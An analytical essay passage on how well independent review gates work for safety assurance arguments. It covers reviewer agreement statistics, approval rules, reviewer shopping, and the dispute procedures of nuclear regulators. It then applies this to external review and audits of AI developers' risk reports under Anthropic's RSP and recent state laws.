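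Suppose instead that the two reviewers miss the same defects and raise the same false alarms. They now agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but 40% of unsound arguments still pass, and paying for the second review has not changed any decision.

Real reviewers probably share some blind spots and not others. For example, 30% of the unsound arguments might have a defect that neither reviewer knows enough to notice, such as a battery problem when neither understands batteries. If each reviewer rejects six in seven of the other unsound arguments, each still rejects 60% overall. Kappa rises to 0.44, but approval becomes less reliable because unsound arguments now make up 9% of those that both accept. Hiring more reviewers with the same background would not stop that 30% from passing, however many were hired.

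Reviewers can also agree about something irrelevant. Suppose a fifth of the arguments are badly written, and that writing quality is unrelated to soundness. If each reviewer independently rejects 60% of the badly written arguments and 10% of the well-written ones, the agreement figures are the same as in the original example, but the gate rejects unsound arguments no more often than sound ones.

| How the two reviewers judge | Agreement | Kappa | Share unsound when both accept |
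|---|---|---|---|
| They respond to soundness and err independently | 76% | 0.25 | 5% |
| They respond to soundness but share some blind spots | 82% | 0.44 | 9% |
| They respond to soundness and make all the same mistakes | 100% | 1.00 | 10% |
| They respond to the quality of the writing | 76% | 0.25 | 20% |

Neither agreement nor disagreement among reviewers can show whether approval by review is useful. Planting known defects in arguments would be more informative, since it shows which defects lead each reviewer to reject an argument and whether two reviewers miss the same ones.

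Adding a second reviewer may also make each reviewer less careful. *The Efficacy of Peer Checking as an Error Capture and Recovery Measure* (2023), commissioned by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, reviewed 40 papers on having one person check another's work. Five supported the practice, nine provided evidence against it and 26 were mixed. The most common explanation for failures was diffusion of responsibility, in which people take less care because somebody else is also responsible. In the worked example, if two reviewers took less care and each rejected only 37% of unsound arguments instead of 60%, about 40% would get past both, the same as with one careful reviewer.

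Most of the papers covered healthcare tasks such as giving medicines, and few were controlled experiments, so they apply only loosely to reviews of assurance arguments. ONR could not confirm or refute the common assumption that more independent checks catch more errors.

### Comparing approval rules

A company with several reviewers needs a rule for turning their verdicts into a decision. The table shows the results of applying some possible rules to the same 1,000 arguments, again assuming that the reviewers' errors are independent.

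| Rule for approval | Unsound arguments accepted (of 200) | Sound arguments rejected (of 800) | Share of accepted arguments that are unsound | Average reviews per argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 80 | 80 | 10.0% | 1 |
| Either of two accepts | 128 | 8 | 13.9% | 2 |
| Both of two accept | 32 | 152 | 4.7% | 2 |
| Majority of three accepts | 70 | 22 | 8.3% | 3 |
| Two reviewers, with a third after a split | 70 | 22 | 8.3% | 2.24 |
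| All three accept | 13 | 217 | 2.1% | 3 |

A majority vote of three reviewers produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer does. A company can get the same verdicts with fewer reviews by calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree.

The third reviewer's vote is weak evidence on its own. Of the 168 arguments that pass only because the third reviewer accepts them, 23% are unsound, compared with 20% of arguments that nobody has reviewed. If a company records these arguments only as "accepted", it can't tell later which ones depended on the third vote.

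Requiring both of two reviewers to accept an argument lets through 38 fewer unsound arguments than majority voting, but rejects about 130 more sound ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile if accepting an unsound argument does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. It seems reasonable for full use of the cart among warehouse staff, where a wrong rejection might lead to a month of extra tests and a wrong acceptance might lead to a death. It probably isn't reasonable for a trial in one empty aisle.

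Counting votes also discards the reviewer's reason for rejecting the argument. After a split, the company could ask someone to investigate the objection instead of asking for a third overall verdict. Greenwell's reviewers accepted nearly all of each other's findings once they had seen them, so this may be easier than reviewing the argument from scratch. Suppose the investigator upholds 90% of the objections to unsound arguments and dismisses 90% of the objections to sound ones. The company then accepts 42 unsound arguments and rejects 22 sound ones. About 5% of the accepted arguments are unsound, which is nearly as low as when both reviewers must accept, and the company rejects far fewer sound arguments. The 90% figures may be too optimistic, though, because people who readily accept reports of real defects may also readily accept reports of imaginary ones.

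### Choosing the reviewer and trying again

These rules assume that the developer doesn't control who reviews the argument. That assumption would not hold if the developer could commission confidential reviews, stop at the first acceptance and show only that review to the authorities.

| Reviewers the developer is willing to try | Unsound arguments that win an acceptance | Share of accepted arguments that are unsound |
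|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 19% |

With up to five attempts, review has almost no effect, because the share of approved arguments that are unsound is close to the 20% that were unsound to begin with. The developer gains from extra attempts only because the reviewers disagree. If they all gave the same verdict on every argument, resubmitting a rejected argument would never get it approved.

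Developers can benefit from disagreement among reviewers without hiding anything from them. Suppose half of all reviewers are strict and reject 80% of unsound arguments and 15% of sound ones, while the other half are lenient and reject 40% of unsound arguments and 5% of sound ones. If reviewers are assigned at random, 40% of unsound arguments pass. If every developer picks a lenient reviewer, 60% pass. A developer might do this by rehiring a reviewer who seemed reasonable and easy to work with.

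A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning reviewers itself, or by requiring developers to register each review before it starts and publish it afterwards. If a review is revised, the earlier versions would need to stay public too. For example, METR published both versions of its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, and recommends the original because it covers the report as METR received it.

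Developers should be allowed to repair defects and resubmit, but the new reviewer should receive the earlier review and a list of changes, even though this makes the second review less independent. A reviewer who doesn't know about the earlier rejection gives an unchanged argument another chance to pass by luck. A developer might also remove the information that prompted an objection without fixing the defect. For example, the cart's author could delete the software version from the report on the braking trials, and the next reviewer could not tell that the version was old.

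### How nuclear regulators handle a split

Nuclear regulators have formal procedures for disagreements among their own staff. ONR's *Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion* (2022) covers, among other things, a dispute between the author of an assessment report and the inspector who peer-reviews it. If discussion fails, the procedure goes like this:

1. Either person writes a summary of both views, with the evidence for each and the likely consequences if ONR fails to adopt it. If writing this down settles the matter, the process ends.
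2. Within five working days, an oversight manager checks that the procedure applies and appoints someone to arbitrate. This is normally a manager one level above the people who disagree, without detailed prior involvement in the dispute.
3. The arbitrator meets both sides, takes advice where necessary, and gives a written judgment with its technical basis.
4. Anyone who still disagrees has three working days to appeal to a higher level. The Chief Nuclear Inspector has the final say.

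ONR defers a contested decision until its procedure for resolving the disagreement is finished, so a single inspector can delay a decision but cannot veto it. The procedure aims for consensus, which ONR defines as nobody disagreeing strongly enough to object to the decision taking effect. Inspectors do not have to be equally confident, so two who are 95% and 80% confident might have nothing to resolve.

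The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one process for disagreements about draft documents and another for objections to positions it has already adopted. In the second process, the NRC normally sets up a panel of three, including someone from a list that the objector provides (NRC, 2023). The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the objector and then investigates them, without considering the objector's qualifications or motives. Its report goes to a senior manager, who does not have to follow its recommendations. A dissatisfied employee can appeal.

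The NRC will not reconsider an issue that the same person has already raised unless there is significant new information. This prevents an objector from asking for new panels until one agrees, which is the reverse of reviewer shopping. A gate could apply the same rule to developers who resubmit unchanged arguments.

Both regulators ask someone to examine the reasons for a disagreement instead of counting votes. But the result depends heavily on one senior person, who may also be wrong. Someone could use ONR's register of these disputes to count how often the arbitrator sides with the objector and check whether later events supported the decision. The procedures also start only when somebody objects, so they cannot catch a defect that every inspector has missed.

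The NRC aimed to investigate objections to established positions within 135 business days, and sometimes took longer. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the new goal is 11 to 21 business days. Staff will work on a case full-time and use a screening tool to direct more effort to the issues that matter most for safety. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many past disputes had not been very significant for safety, and that there were about ten formal cases a year or fewer.

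The change makes sense if the screening is accurate. However, reviewers can disagree about how serious a defect is as well as whether it exists, and a screener who wrongly judges an objection to be minor may prevent a proper investigation. The NRC tried the faster timetable on two disputes about draft documents and took an average of 7.5 business days. The process can therefore be quick, but two cases are far too few to judge whether its decisions are as good.

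### External review of AI developers' risk reports

The rules for AI developers are newer and leave more of the decision to the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The version in force since July 2026 requires an external review in two situations:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions.
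- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it can replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or that automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which covers an earlier version of the policy, calls this a very high bar. People can also disagree about how much AI is speeding up research, as METR and Anthropic did in August 2026. The test for omissions is more cautious, because omissions count as significant if any one of the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust decides that they are.

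In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request reviews. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and argues that it should next time. METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway, so developers sometimes seek more review than their rules require.

The policy addresses some problems with reviewer selection. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work for companies like Anthropic. Reviewers can publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information.

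The policy includes no procedure for resolving a disagreement between two external reviewers. Such a disagreement may never appear, because Anthropic can assign sections to different reviewers by expertise. This may improve the review of each section, but if only one reviewer reads a section, nobody can tell whether another would have reached a different conclusion.

The chief executive and the responsible officer, not the external reviewers, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They consider any available external feedback, but the formal external review can begin after they approve the report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if a major part of the case is that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers already create.

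Government rules do not make approval depend on these reviews either. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of leading AI developers. The auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

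Two auditors may agree more easily on whether a company followed its procedures than on whether a catastrophe is unlikely. But agreement on compliance would not establish that a catastrophe is unlikely, because a company could comply perfectly with a weak framework.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, so the selection problem could arise here too. Auditors could easily disagree, since *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) finds little agreement on the key risks of AI and how they might arise.

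### Whether reviewers should decide or advise

One response to unreliable verdicts is to use reviews to find defects and inform whoever makes the decision. If one reviewer of the cart reports that the braking trials used old software, the manager can repeat the trials. If the reviewers disagree for a less specific reason, the manager can allow the cart into one aisle while somebody investigates. A gate that accepts only "yes" or "no" allows neither response, and it cannot record a finding like METR's in 2026 that a conclusion was probably right but poorly supported. Reviewers may also be more candid about a weakness if mentioning it won't automatically stop the project.

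However, a developer can ignore advice. In the worked example, a single reviewer rejects 120 of the 200 unsound arguments. If the rejections are only advice and developers go ahead anyway in half of these cases, 140 unsound arguments get through instead of 80. The case for advice alone therefore depends on how often developers would act on criticism they can ignore. Anthropic revised its pilot report after METR's criticisms even though METR could not block anything, but Anthropic had volunteered for the review and knew that METR would publish the result. A developer under more pressure to release a product might ignore similar criticism.

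A gate could also improve arguments before anyone reviews them, because authors want to avoid the delay of a rejection. Suppose this halves the share of unsound arguments, from 20% to 10%. With a single reviewer, the share of accepted arguments that are unsound falls from 10% to 4.7%, the same improvement as requiring two acceptances while the share of unsound arguments stays at 20%. Authors may instead become careless because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes, which is the diffusion of responsibility that ONR describes. If this doubled the share of unsound arguments to 40%, the share among accepted arguments would rise to 23%. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for assurance arguments.

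Review can act as a gate on releasing a model only if developers cannot change the requirements for passing it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a risk threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Sometimes the threshold will have been badly chosen, but a company waiting to release a model is poorly placed to judge this. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. This would be much closer to a gate than Anthropic's current system of external review.

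A company can combine the two approaches by requiring answers to objections instead of a winning vote. Assurance 2.0 similarly treats a claim as unsupported until somebody deals with its defeaters. Under this rule, the cart could not enter normal service until somebody had investigated every serious objection and recorded why it was wrong, what the company had changed, or why the remaining risk was acceptable. Someone other than the project manager should decide whether each answer is good enough.
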